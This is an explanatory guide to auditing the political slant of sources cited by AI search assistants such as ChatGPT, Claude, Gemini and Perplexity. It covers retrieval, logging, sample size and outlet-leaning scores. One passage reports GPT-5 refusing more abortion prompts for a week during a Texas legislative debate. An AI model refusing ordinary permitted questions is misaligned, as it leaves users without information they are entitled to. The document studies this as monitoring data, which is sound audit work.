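# Auditing the sources of AI search assistants for political slant

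## How an assistant finds and uses its sources

An AI search assistant is a program that looks up pages on the web and answers questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot can all do this. Each is built on a language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The model stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can answer many questions from those alone. But training stops at some date, so the assistant depends on retrieval for anything more recent, such as the state of a Senate race this week or a report that came out yesterday. Retrieval is the step that searches for outside pages and gives their text to the model.

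A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to read, while an assistant merges several pages into one answer and features a few of them prominently. For this reason, Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counts these systems among the gatekeepers of news, a term scholars first applied to editors who select what the public sees. A user who sees ten headlines in a row may notice that they all come from one political side, but a paragraph with three links gives the user less to go on. A source audit systematically checks which pages an assistant draws on, which outlets publish them, and whether they lean to one side.

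### From question to citation

Take an invented example. A user asks whether raising the federal minimum wage would cost jobs.

The assistant may answer without searching. In OpenAI's developer interface, through which programs send questions to a model, search is optional unless the developer requires it, according to the company's *Web search* documentation. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of 380 requests and Google's gemini-3.5-flash in 88.2%, while Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot skip the search, searched every time. An answer written without a search comes from the model's weights and has no sources to audit.

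If a search does run, the model first turns the question into queries. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. For a question about the minimum wage, these might be "minimum wage increase job losses estimate" and "minimum wage employment study 2026". A query about job losses will bring back different pages, by different authors, than a query about family incomes. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) found that models differed in what they searched for when asked about politics. The study put the same question about each of 35 US Senate races to five models on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched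 for the candidates' positions.

The assistant's queries go to an index, a stored catalogue of web pages with a method for ranking them. Some assistants use a public search company's index. Microsoft says Copilot sends its queries to Bing, and OpenAI says the versions of ChatGPT for businesses and universities may do so too. An auditor still cannot type the question into a search engine and treat the results as the assistant's sources. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed 651 questions about home internet service through the developer interfaces of OpenAI and Google. Of the pages that OpenAI's model retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the queries the model had written.

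Next, the model reads the search results, though it may not read all of them. OpenAI lets developers set how much text from the results reaches the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent Claude models can write and run code that filters the results before the model reads them. The model then writes its answer and attaches links to a few pages. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, OpenAI's model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth, so much of the selection had happened before the model began writing. The replay used shopping questions and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the proportions may well differ for politics and for larger models.

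### Five sets of pages

Pages drop out at each of these steps, and an outsider can see some of the resulting sets much better than others.

| Set of pages | What determines it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that exist on the question | What people have published | A sample, never the whole |
| Pages the system may read | The index, along with crawler blocks, licences and allow-lists | Parts, such as publishers' public instructions to crawlers |
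| Pages retrieved | The queries and the ranking | Often a list, mainly through developer interfaces |
| Pages cited | The model, as it writes | All of them, in the answer |
| Pages that shaped the wording | The model, as it writes | None directly |

Auditors' access varies most for the retrieved pages. OpenAI gives developers a field that it says lists every address the model consulted. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows that the interface for Claude returns the query and the address of each result but encrypts the page text, so an auditor can see which pages came back but not which passages the model received. The ordinary apps show users less, only a panel of sources and, in Copilot's case, the exact query. The developer interface also doesn't fully reproduce the app's behavior. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT cited a far wider range of sites than gpt-5.4-mini did.

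An outsider also can't be sure that a provider's list is complete. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined almost 14,000 answers from the spring of 2025. Sonar's logs showed a median of ten pages visited, and its answers cited a median of five. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, both medians were two. The researchers suspected that the medians matched because OpenAI was trimming its logs to the pages the model ended up citing. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from the logs. OpenAI's newer logs look fuller. Those that Chen and Koudas collected in 2026 hold nearly nine times as many pages as the answers cited, and they include all 22,315 cited addresses. This is consistent with complete logs, but only OpenAI can compare them with what its system fetched.

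The last set in the table is not always a subset of the one before it. A model can take its framing from a page it never links to, or attach a link to a sentence it would have written without that page. Suppose the search on the minimum wage returned 26 pages, ten from left-leaning outlets, ten from right-leaning ones and six from the centre, and that all three cited pages came from the left. A count of citations would show a strong left lean, while a count of retrieved pages would show none. Neither count shows which pages the answer depends on. To find out, an auditor has to change the pages and see whether the answer changes.

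### Weights and retrieval

An answer can be slanted because of the pages or because of the model, and the two causes need different remedies. A model may describe the minimum wage one way after reading three pages from an employers' federation and another way after reading three from a trade union in a fresh conversation. The source effect is the change in an answer when the same model is given different sources. Two models may also disagree after reading the same six pages, because each weighs and summarises them in its own way. The model effect is the change in an answer when the model changes and the sources stay the same.

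Two experiments by Chen and Koudas isolate the model's own influence on its answers. In one, they showed two models the same eight sources for each of 100 questions and varied only the order. OpenAI's model cited a given source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's model cited it 57 to 59% of the time regardless of position. In the other experiment, they had the models rank products from written profiles and told them that the brand names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of the OpenAI model's answers under one name and in 39% under another. Nothing in the prompt explains that gap, which leaves what the model had learned about the names in training. The political parallel would be a candidate's or party's name more than a newspaper's, because in a related test, revealing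 who had published each excerpt changed the rankings much less than revealing the brands.

The effects of a model's weights and of retrieval are hard to separate in a running system because the model writes the search queries. When OpenAI's model had recommended a brand for a question without searching, it later included that brand in its searches in 67% of cases, against 11% for other brands. Similarly, a model that associates the minimum wage with a particular think tank might search for that think tank by name, and the think tank's pages would then appear among the sources. A lopsided list of sources therefore doesn't prove that the index caused the imbalance.

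### Composition, slant and concentration

Source composition is the share of an assistant's retrieved or cited sources that comes from each outlet or kind of outlet. The term is descriptive and does not imply fault. In Miyazaki and Thompson's Senate study, about a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news sources. For most pairs of models, the overlap in sources was below 10%, even when both answered an identical question within a day.

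Slant is a systematic lean toward one political side, in wording, selection or emphasis, measured against a stated standard. Concentration is the degree to which a few outlets account for most of the sources. Yang measured the two separately, with an index of inequality for concentration and a leaning score for each outlet based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared its pages. The example below shows why one number cannot measure both. In it, three imaginary assistants each give ten citations on the minimum wage. Left-leaning outlets score −0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, centrist ones 0 and right-leaning ones +0.5. The standard is an even split between the sides.

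| Assistant | Its ten citations | Average leaning | Largest outlet's share | Space given to the case for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten left-leaning outlets, once each | −0.5 | 10% | 50% |
| B | One centrist news agency, ten times | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| C | Five left-leaning and five right-leaning outlets, once each | 0 | 10% | 80% |

Assistant A'sselection of sources is slanted but not concentrated. Assistant B's selection has no slant, but it is as concentrated as possible, so any error the agency makes will appear in its answers. Assistant C would pass both checks on its sources, but its text favours one side.

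How much slant an auditor finds in A depends on the baseline. If most of the detailed reporting on the minimum wage came from left-leaning outlets, a list drawn fairly from that reporting would also lean left. An auditor who compared the list with the available coverage would then find less slant than one who expected an even split.

### What the laboratories' own tests leave out

Companies that build these assistants test them for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A second model graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the assistant's own or covering one side more fully. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, and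 estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any sign of bias. It excluded behaviour tied to web search from the test, saying that this "involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection".

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics, for example to argue for one party's health policy and then for the other's. A grading model judged whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%. GPT-5 reached 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic does not state whether web search was on. It specifies thinking modes and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) but mentions no search tool in the report or in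 *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the overview it published with the test data. The grading instructions cover the quality of the evidence in a response, including reputable statistics, but not the political leaning of the outlets that supplied it.

Later updates have not filled the gap. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that more than 600 prompts about the US midterms triggered a web search 92% and 95% of the time, but it did not report which sites the searches returned. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still cited the company's test from the previous autumn. It also announced that ChatGPT would draw vote counts from the Associated Press and voting rules from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation. These arrangements do not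 cover the sources for answers on policy questions such as the minimum wage.

There is a case for testing a model separately from its search results. A company can retrain its model, but search results change from day to day and are partly controlled by others, so a test without search measures the model itself more cleanly. Neither company's test shows whether a model that treats both sides fairly on its own would also correct for a one-sided set of pages, because neither company reports how its model handles such pages. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude searches on more than nine in ten questions about the midterms, so most of the election answers its users read depend on a selection of pages that the published scores do not cover.

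An audit of that selection starts with a fixed list of questions and a record of every source the assistant retrieves and cites. The auditor scores the outlets and the text for political leaning, measures how concentrated the sources are, and compares the results with a baseline chosen in advance. The auditor then swaps the sources in experiments to test whether any slant in them affects the answers. It is worth tracing the cause and trying a correction only after these experiments.

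## Choosing the questions and recording the sources

An auditor can collect questions from real users or write new ones. Real questions show what people ask and how they phrase it, including spelling mistakes. Written questions can cover a chosen set of issues evenly, and the auditor can change one word at a time. Both kinds can mislead, because researchers may write questions that few people ask, and the people whose questions end up in a public dataset may not resemble an assistant's ordinary users.

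### Real questions: the Search Arena data

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a large set of real questions in *Search Arena*. They added a search tab to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025 they collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries. About 58% of the prompts were in English, 12% in Russian and 7% in Chinese.

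Yang used these conversations to study news citations. The analysis covers 12 search models (five from Perplexity, four from OpenAI and three from Google), whose answers contain 366,087 citations. To find the news sites, Yang matched the cited sites against a list of news domains compiled from rating organisations, media directories and earlier academic work. This identified 1,795 outlets, which received 32,865 citations, or 9% of the total.

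One strength of the design is that researchers did not have to guess what people ask. Another is that models from three companies answered questions from the same pool of users. But most of the questions were not about politics. Yang sorted them by machine into ten topics, and the subjects included share prices, diet, sport, song lyrics, comics, and fights between fictional characters. The topic closest to politics was labelled "news updates".

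A later audit gives a rough idea of how rare political questions were. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, searched the same dataset and began with 11,185 distinct questions in English, of which 1,325 (12%) were about politics or health. After they dropped questions about other countries, 175 on US politics remained, according to the paper's tables (its text once swaps this figure with the 257 for health).

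This limits what we can conclude about political answers from Yang's results. Yang found that left-leaning outlets received far more citations than right-leaning ones, but the citations come from answers about phones and football as well as elections. Yang also checked whether questions closer to "news updates" drew more partisan sources, found no significant link, and concluded that the pattern came mainly from the systems and not from what users asked. This is a weak test for politics because the keywords that define the "news updates" topic are phrases such as "latest news" and "news today".

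Most of the citations in the pooled figures also come from one company. Perplexity's models wrote 43% of the answers but supplied 70% of the citations, because they cited about nine pages per answer and OpenAI's cited fewer than two. Yang reports most results by company because models from the same company cited similar sources. This also keeps Perplexity's citations from outweighing the others, so auditors who compare assistants should do the same.

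### Political questions and their wording

A sample of all questions suits an auditor who wants to know what a typical user sees, but it wastes most of the effort if the audit is about slant in political answers. A list of political questions is better for that purpose, and the kind of political question also matters.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports how six models answered 20 questions about each of ten US states in English and Spanish, for 2,400 answers in all. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions about topics such as registration and identification, which the researchers had checked with current and former election officials. Government sites received 60% of the citations in the answers to these questions. The other five were leading questions built on false or misleading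 claims, for instance about voting machines, and news media received 40% of the citations in the answers to them. An audit that asked only about registration deadlines would therefore find few news outlets to score. The comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, though, because the leading questions were also about different subjects.

Paired wording does isolate it. The auditor writes each question three ways, once as neutrally as possible and once from each side, and keeps the subject fixed. On the minimum wage the versions might be:

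- "What would happen if Congress raised the federal minimum wage?"
- "How many jobs would a higher federal minimum wage destroy?"
- "How many families would a higher federal minimum wage lift out of poverty?"

Researchers have used this design on ordinary search engines. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) tested Google and Bing with Democratic, Republican and neutral queries before the 2024 US election, and *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) compared left, right and neutral queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. In both studies, the leaning of the query changed the mix of outlets in the results.

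Using only neutral wording takes less work and gives the assistant no political cue to follow. But many users ask loaded questions, and wording that looks neutral to the auditor may not look neutral to someone else. If an auditor asks each question in two versions, one loaded toward each side, they can report both the average over the two versions and the gap between them. The average is fair only if the versions are equally loaded, so it helps to have people from both parties read them first.

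In *Sources of Truth*, adding "List your Sources." to a question raised ChatGPT's average from 27 citations to 37 but barely changed the number for Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The mix of source types changed by about two percentage points at most. An auditor who adds the phrase gets more data from ChatGPT, but is testing a question that most users would not ask.

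### The app or the developer interface

People use the apps, but a program can query a developer interface thousands of times under fixed settings. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two differ, using 117 shopping questions from real chat logs. The researchers put each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second later, to the matching developer interface. Of the sites displayed in at least one of the two answers, an average of 12.0% appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

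Part of that gap is normal variation between runs. Two runs of the same question shared only 26.0% of their sites on the ChatGPT website and 29.8% on Gemini's. The rest of the gap followed a pattern. Gemini's developer interface was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to show YouTube and 29 points more likely to show Reddit.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found even less agreement between the ChatGPT website and the developer interface, using 401 test questions on social bias and safety. They ran each question three times through each, within one week and with what OpenAI lists as the same model. Only about 7% of the cited sites appeared in both sets of answers. Neither study asked about the news or elections, so the gap could be larger or smaller for political questions. But both give good reason not to present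 results from a developer interface as what users see.

The interface's one great advantage for a source audit is that it lists the retrieved pages. It makes sense to take the main sample from the app, use the interface for retrieved pages and experiments, and send some questions through both to measure how their results differ.

Collecting from apps takes more work. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues automated a real browser, opened a fresh profile for every question and routed the traffic through home internet connections in the Netherlands. They still could not tell from the ChatGPT page which model had answered. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models but had to type the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, because Meta offers no similar interface. They warn that Meta's results are not directly comparable with the rest.

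A fresh, logged-out session shows how the assistant responds to a user it has no stored information about. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that most major assistants now store facts about their users across conversations. If those facts affect which sources the assistant chooses, logged-out sessions will not show the effect. An auditor can also test accounts with different histories, but should analyse them separately.

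### Dates, places and languages

Collecting answers on a single day takes little work and holds the news constant, so it can be enough to compare two assistants. It doesn't reliably show how an assistant generally behaves, because one big story may fill the results that day. Companies also change their systems without announcing it, and auditors can't go back and collect the answers an assistant would have given last month. In the weekly monitoring that Metaxa and Engler describe, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills, and returned to its earlier rate a week later. An audit done only in that week would have recorded an unusually high refusal rate.

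Kulp (2025) reports that researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024 until the November election, and gathered more than 16 million answers. A smaller audit can spread its questions over about ten days within a period of several weeks. Auditors should question every assistant on the same days and shuffle the order of the assistants, so that no assistant always answers from the morning's news.

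Repeating a question on the same day reveals sources that a single request misses. On the ChatGPT website, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saw an average of 2.65 different sites per question after one request and 5.56 after three, and the number was still rising. Metaxa and Engler estimate that a reliable result for one prompt takes 15 to 25 repeats. An auditor needs about that many to describe the sources for one question. To describe a whole policy area, it's usually better to spend the same money on more questions.

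Location can change the sources even when the language stays the same. In Yang's regression, the left-leaning share of news citations for questions in English was about ten points higher for users in Russia and Mexico than for users in the United States. Auditors can fix the location with a proxy, a server that makes a request appear to come from a chosen place. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used proxies in five EU countries before the European Parliament election of 2024, and in 15 Democratic and Republican counties before that year's US presidential election. In the European part, the team queried search engines in English on 6 June and in the local languages on 7 June, so any difference between the languages could partly reflect a day's change in the news.

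Language also affects whether an assistant gives any sources. About 3% of the English answers to the leading election questions had no links, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT gave no sources in 23% of its answers to health questions in Japanese and 33% in Twi, a language of Ghana. An audit of American political slant should therefore fix the country and the language, and treat Spanish as a second sample with its own results.

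### What to log

Much of this information is impossible to recover later, so it is worth saving more than the planned analysis needs.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact question, wording version, language and location | To compare like with like |
| Date and time | To match the answer to the news of the day |
| App or interface, model version if shown, settings, login state | To tell a change in the system from a change in the news |
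| Whether a search ran, and the queries | To see what the model looked for |
| Retrieved pages, in order | To study selection before the model wrote its answer |
| Cited pages, with their place in the answer or side panel | To count what users can see |
| Full answer and a screenshot | To measure slant in the text and settle disputes |
| Text of every page, saved the same day | To check what the page said at the time |
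| Outcome: answered, refused, no links, or error | To keep real zeros apart from failures |

Citations can appear in more than one place. In the shopping study, Google's AI Overviews displayed an average of 4.9 sites in the text and 5.8 in a side panel. The ChatGPT website has a collapsible panel of extra sources that OpenAI's developer interface lacks. Auditors who count citations in different places will get different results from the same answer, so the log needs a separate column for each place.

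Web addresses need cleaning before anyone counts them. The usual steps are to follow redirects to the final page, delete the tracking codes at the end of the address, and shorten the address to its registered domain, so that www.nimh.nih.gov becomes nih.gov. The full address should stay in the log, because a newspaper's news and opinion pages usually share one domain.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also recorded a zero only when they could see that an answer displayed no sources. If their software failed to read the sources, they marked the entry as missing. Recording these failures as zeros would make an assistant seem to cite sources less often than it does.

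### What goes missing

An average over citations leaves out answers without links, and those answers are not a random subset. In *Sources of Truth*, 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, against 0.3% of Perplexity's. When de la Fuente and colleagues checked answers to ordinary voters' questions, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, while 71% of all English answers and 55% of all Spanish ones were both accurate and complete. The share of answers without links should therefore be reported with every result about sources, separately for each assistant and each wording. If an assistant shows links for one side's questions and not for the other's, an average over its citations won't show the difference.

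Other losses happen after the assistant answers, when the auditor tries to read the cited pages. An audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, which set out to measure how often assistants cite pages written by AI, shows how large these losses can be. The researchers combined the 432 questions on politics and health from Search Arena with 280 on the environment from users of a climate chatbot, because they had found no suitable environmental questions in the Arena data. They put all 712 questions to the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages, and 8.8% of the answers cited none.

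Their software could extract text from only 19,154 of the pages, leaving 27.1% unread. It could not fetch 16.2% of all the cited sources because they appeared to be videos, images or similar files, and about another 4% were PDFs. By subtraction, about 7% were pages that were inaccessible or had been taken down.

Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 3,056 (16%) of the readable pages as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers treat 16% as a lower bound for the pages they could read, because Pangram had missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. It made no errors on 200 human texts from before ChatGPT. Pangram's accuracy on the audited pages is unknown because they have no labels to check its results against.

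The unread pages also add uncertainty. The AI-generated share of all cited pages would be 12% (3,056 of 26,266) if none of the unread pages were AI-generated, and 39% if all of them were. The true share is very unlikely to be near 39%, since Pangram analyzes text and many of the unread pages were videos or images. But an auditor can quickly calculate such a range for any text measure to show how much the result depends on unread pages.

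Missing pages are less of a problem when the auditor scores the political leaning of outlets, because the address still identifies the outlet. Measuring slant in a page's wording requires the text, so missing pages shrink the sample and could also bias the result. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research which found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. If the same sites also block an auditor's software, the text sample will contain too little of their reporting. Saving pages on the day the assistant answers reduces losses from deletions but not from blocks.

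### How many answers are enough

Suppose an auditor collects 200 answers about the minimum wage with five citations each, and a quarter of the 1,000 citations go to right-leaning outlets. The textbook margin of error for a share p among n independent observations is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the margin is 2.7 percentage points.

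But the citations are not independent. All five in an answer come from the same question and usually from the same few searches, so an answer that cites one right-leaning outlet is more likely to cite another. The within-answer correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. At 0, knowing one citation's leaning tells the auditor nothing about the others in that answer, and at 1 all five always match. The design effect is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance. For m citations per answer it is:

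design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 1,000 citations are then equivalent to about 455 independent ones (1,000 / 2.2), and the margin of error grows to 4.0 points. The auditor would need 440 answers to bring it back to 2.7 points.

| Sample, with ρ = 0.3 | Citations | Effective citations | Margin on a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, 5 citations each | 1,000 | 455 | 4.0 points |
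| 200 answers, 10 citations each | 2,000 | 541 | 3.7 points |
| 400 answers, 5 citations each | 2,000 | 909 | 2.8 points |

Doubling the number of answers helps an audit far more than doubling the citations in each. Getting many citations per answer therefore doesn't make up for asking few questions.

Answers to the same question also resemble each other. Suppose the 200 answers came from 40 questions, each asked five times, and the correlation between citations in different answers to the same question is 0.2. For each citation, there are four others in its own answer and 20 in the other answers to its question. The design effect rises to 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.2 = 6.2, which leaves about 161 effective citations and a margin of 6.7 points.

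Nobody knows the correlations in advance, and the number of citations varies from answer to answer, but the bootstrap handles both problems. The auditor draws 200 answers at random from the 200 collected, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the share. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results give an approximate confidence interval. The auditor must draw whole answers, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) recommends, because drawing single citations would again overstate the precision, as the 2.7-point figure did. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026) draws whole queries, which is the right unit when each question has several answers, but its intervals cover only responses that contain citations.

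An auditor can also check whether a few answers with very long source lists are skewing the result. In *Sources of Truth*, ChatGPT's English answers had an average of 32 citations, but the medians for all three products were between 10 and 12, so a few very long lists had pulled the average up. In a pooled count, one answer with 200 links outweighs 15 ordinary ones. The auditor can instead compute the share within each answer and then average over answers. If this changes the result much, a few answers are driving the pooled figure.

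Comparisons need larger samples than single estimates. If two assistants each have a margin of 4.0 points and the samples are independent, the margin on the difference between them is 5.7 points, so measured shares of 25% and 30% could easily come from assistants whose true shares are the same. Asking both assistants the same questions usually narrows this margin, because hard or one-sided questions then affect both. Before collecting any data, Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference in accuracy, equivalent to about ten points around a share of 50%. That number is for comparing one measured share with a fixed value. With two separate sets of questions, the same standard formula requires about 393 in each.

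## Scoring outlets by political leaning

An audit's log can be summarized as a list of domains with a count for each. To measure slant, the auditor also needs a leaning score for every outlet, a number or label that places it on a left-right scale. Researchers can derive these scores from the people who share an outlet's pages, human raters, a language model's answers, or the outlet's wording.

### Audience scores

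Audience scores are based on the assumption that people mostly share articles they agree with. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) studied 10.1 million American Facebook users and scored news sites by the stated political views of the people who shared them. *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) used voter registration instead. It compared the fractions of registered Republicans and Democrats who had posted links to a site on Twitter, and dropped sites with fewer than 50 shares. DomainDemo, the dataset behind Yang's leaning results, takes a similar approach. Yang and the dataset's other creators matched more than 1.5 million Twitter users to voter records and scored over 129,000 domains.

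Scores of this kind usually take the form:

score = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared the site, and d is the fraction of its Democrats. A site that only Democrats share scores −1, and one that only Republicans share scores +1. A score of −0.33 means that Democrats were twice as likely as Republicans to share the site.

Because r and d are fractions, the score doesn't depend on how many Democrats and Republicans are in the panel. Suppose a panel has 60,000 Democrats and 40,000 Republicans, and 600 of the Democrats and 400 of the Republicans share a site. Both fractions are 1%, so the score is 0. Raw counts would give −0.2, only because the panel has more Democrats.

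*Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) scored links on Twitter without this correction. The average link scored −0.39, partly because Twitter's users leaned Democratic. The *New York Times* scored −0.59 and the *Wall Street Journal* −0.34, so the *Journal* was slightly to the right of the average despite its negative score. With cut-offs at −0.33 and +0.33, both newspapers would count as left-leaning. Yang applies the same cut-offs to DomainDemo's scores instead, and labels both newspapers centre.

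A score of 0 means only that the two parties shared a site equally, not that its articles are neutral. Green and colleagues also point out that a reputation can sustain itself. If Republicans avoid the *New York Times* because they think it leans left, its audience will lean left whatever it prints.

### Human ratings

*Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) describes how AllSides, a news aggregator, combines several methods to label outlets. Readers from across the political spectrum rate articles without knowing who published them, editors from different sides review the outlet's work, and visitors can agree or disagree with the published label. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news sources, examines an outlet's editorial positions in 16 areas, including abortion, taxes and workers' rights. At Ad Fontes Media, panels of three people, one each from the left, centre and right,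 rate individual articles.

Unlike audience scores, these organisations' ratings take into account what an outlet publishes. But a single label can hide a mixture of positions. *LLMs left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) reports that MBFC places *The Economist* in the centre, while AllSides and Ad Fontes place it slightly to the left. GPT-4 called it centre-right, citing its support for free markets, and also mentioned its cultural liberalism. For an audit of answers about the minimum wage, the magazine's position on economics matters more than its position on abortion.

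Ratings can also be plainly wrong. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) compared the AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings and found three outlets that AllSides put on the right and Ad Fontes put on the left: the Daily Signal, Newsmax and Mic. The paper sided with AllSides on the first two and with Ad Fontes on Mic, which a press report had described as progressive. Rating Newsmax left of centre looks more like an error in a data file than a judgment, and an auditor with only one set of ratings would not have caught it.

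### Language models as raters

A language model can label thousands of outlets cheaply. Hernandes and Corsi gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 sites from MBFC's database and asked it to place each on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, without looking anything up. The rank correlation with MBFC's labels was 0.89, where 1 means identical order. But GPT-4 left about two-thirds of the sites unrated, so the correlation presumably covers only the other 2,000 or so. It most often skipped little-known sites and those that MBFC placed in the centre. On average, it put sites 0.08 of a step to the left of MBFC's label.

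The correlation was much weaker within some groups. Among sites that MBFC called left, it fell to 0.12. Among 41 news agencies it was 0.28, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Agencies matter a great deal in a source audit. In Yang's data, Reuters and the Associated Press supplied 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably recognise more outlets. Their training data may also include MBFC's ratings, so a model that agrees with MBFC may be repeating its labels. A model's labels need checking even when it reads the articles themselves. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) had newer models label 12,000 political articles, and even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had much room for improvement.

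Adding a second model doesn't help much, because models tend to agree with each other. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models to rate the credibility of news outlets, rather than their political leaning. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other and 0.59 with those of human experts. All eight models showed a liberal bias by default, and when the researchers gave a model a partisan identity, its ratings shifted to favour that side. An auditor who uses an assistant's own model to rate its sources may therefore miss a slant that the ratings share with the assistant.

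A more detailed prompt makes a model's labels easier to check. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) prompts a model about one of MBFC's policy areas at a time, defines left and right for that area, requires a reason, and allows the answer "unknown". An auditor studying the minimum wage could then use only the labels for economic policy and workers' rights.

### Where the scores agree

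The different methods rank outlets in much the same order. DomainDemo's scores agree closely with both AllSides and MBFC. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues trained a model on experts' ratings of articles and averaged its scores for each outlet. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the Facebook audience scores of Bakshy and colleagues.

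However, two scales can be highly correlated but place the centre differently. Adding 0.3 to every score on a scale would not change its correlation with any other scale, but it would move many outlets across a cut-off. AllSides, Ad Fontes and MBFC, for example, all place the *New York Times* left of centre, while it counts as a centre outlet under Yang's cut-offs. Two auditors could therefore rank every outlet in the same order and still report very different shares of left-leaning sources for the same assistant.

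### Yang's results

DomainDemo had scores for 92% of the news outlets that Yang identified in the Search Arena data, and the scored outlets received 98.6% of the news citations. Yang classified outlets scoring below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above +0.33 as right-leaning and those in between as centre. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

| Company | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right | Left divided by right |
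|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 14.2 points | 48 |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 25.5 points | 33 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 22.4 points | 20 |

The text of Yang's paper swaps the centre shares of Google and Perplexity. The chart shows them correctly, and its rows add up to 100% apart from rounding.

For all three companies, left-leaning outlets received more citations than right-leaning ones. Yang also notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together received over 98% of the citations, and treats this as a sign of liberal bias. That total is less informative than it looks, because most of it comes from centre outlets. Adding centre and right-leaning outlets instead gives between 74% and 86%.

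Which company leans furthest left depends on how the auditor summarises the shares. Subtracting the right-leaning share from the left-leaning share puts Google first and OpenAI last. Dividing the left-leaning share by the right-leaning share puts OpenAI first, even though its models cited left-leaning outlets least often. The difference shows how many more left-leaning than right-leaning citations a user will see in every hundred. The ratio leaves out the centre and becomes unstable when one side is very small. OpenAI's right-leaning share of 0.3% is roughly 23 citations out of about 7,500. Fifteen more from right-leaning outlets would have brought its ratio below Google's, while its difference would have barely changed.

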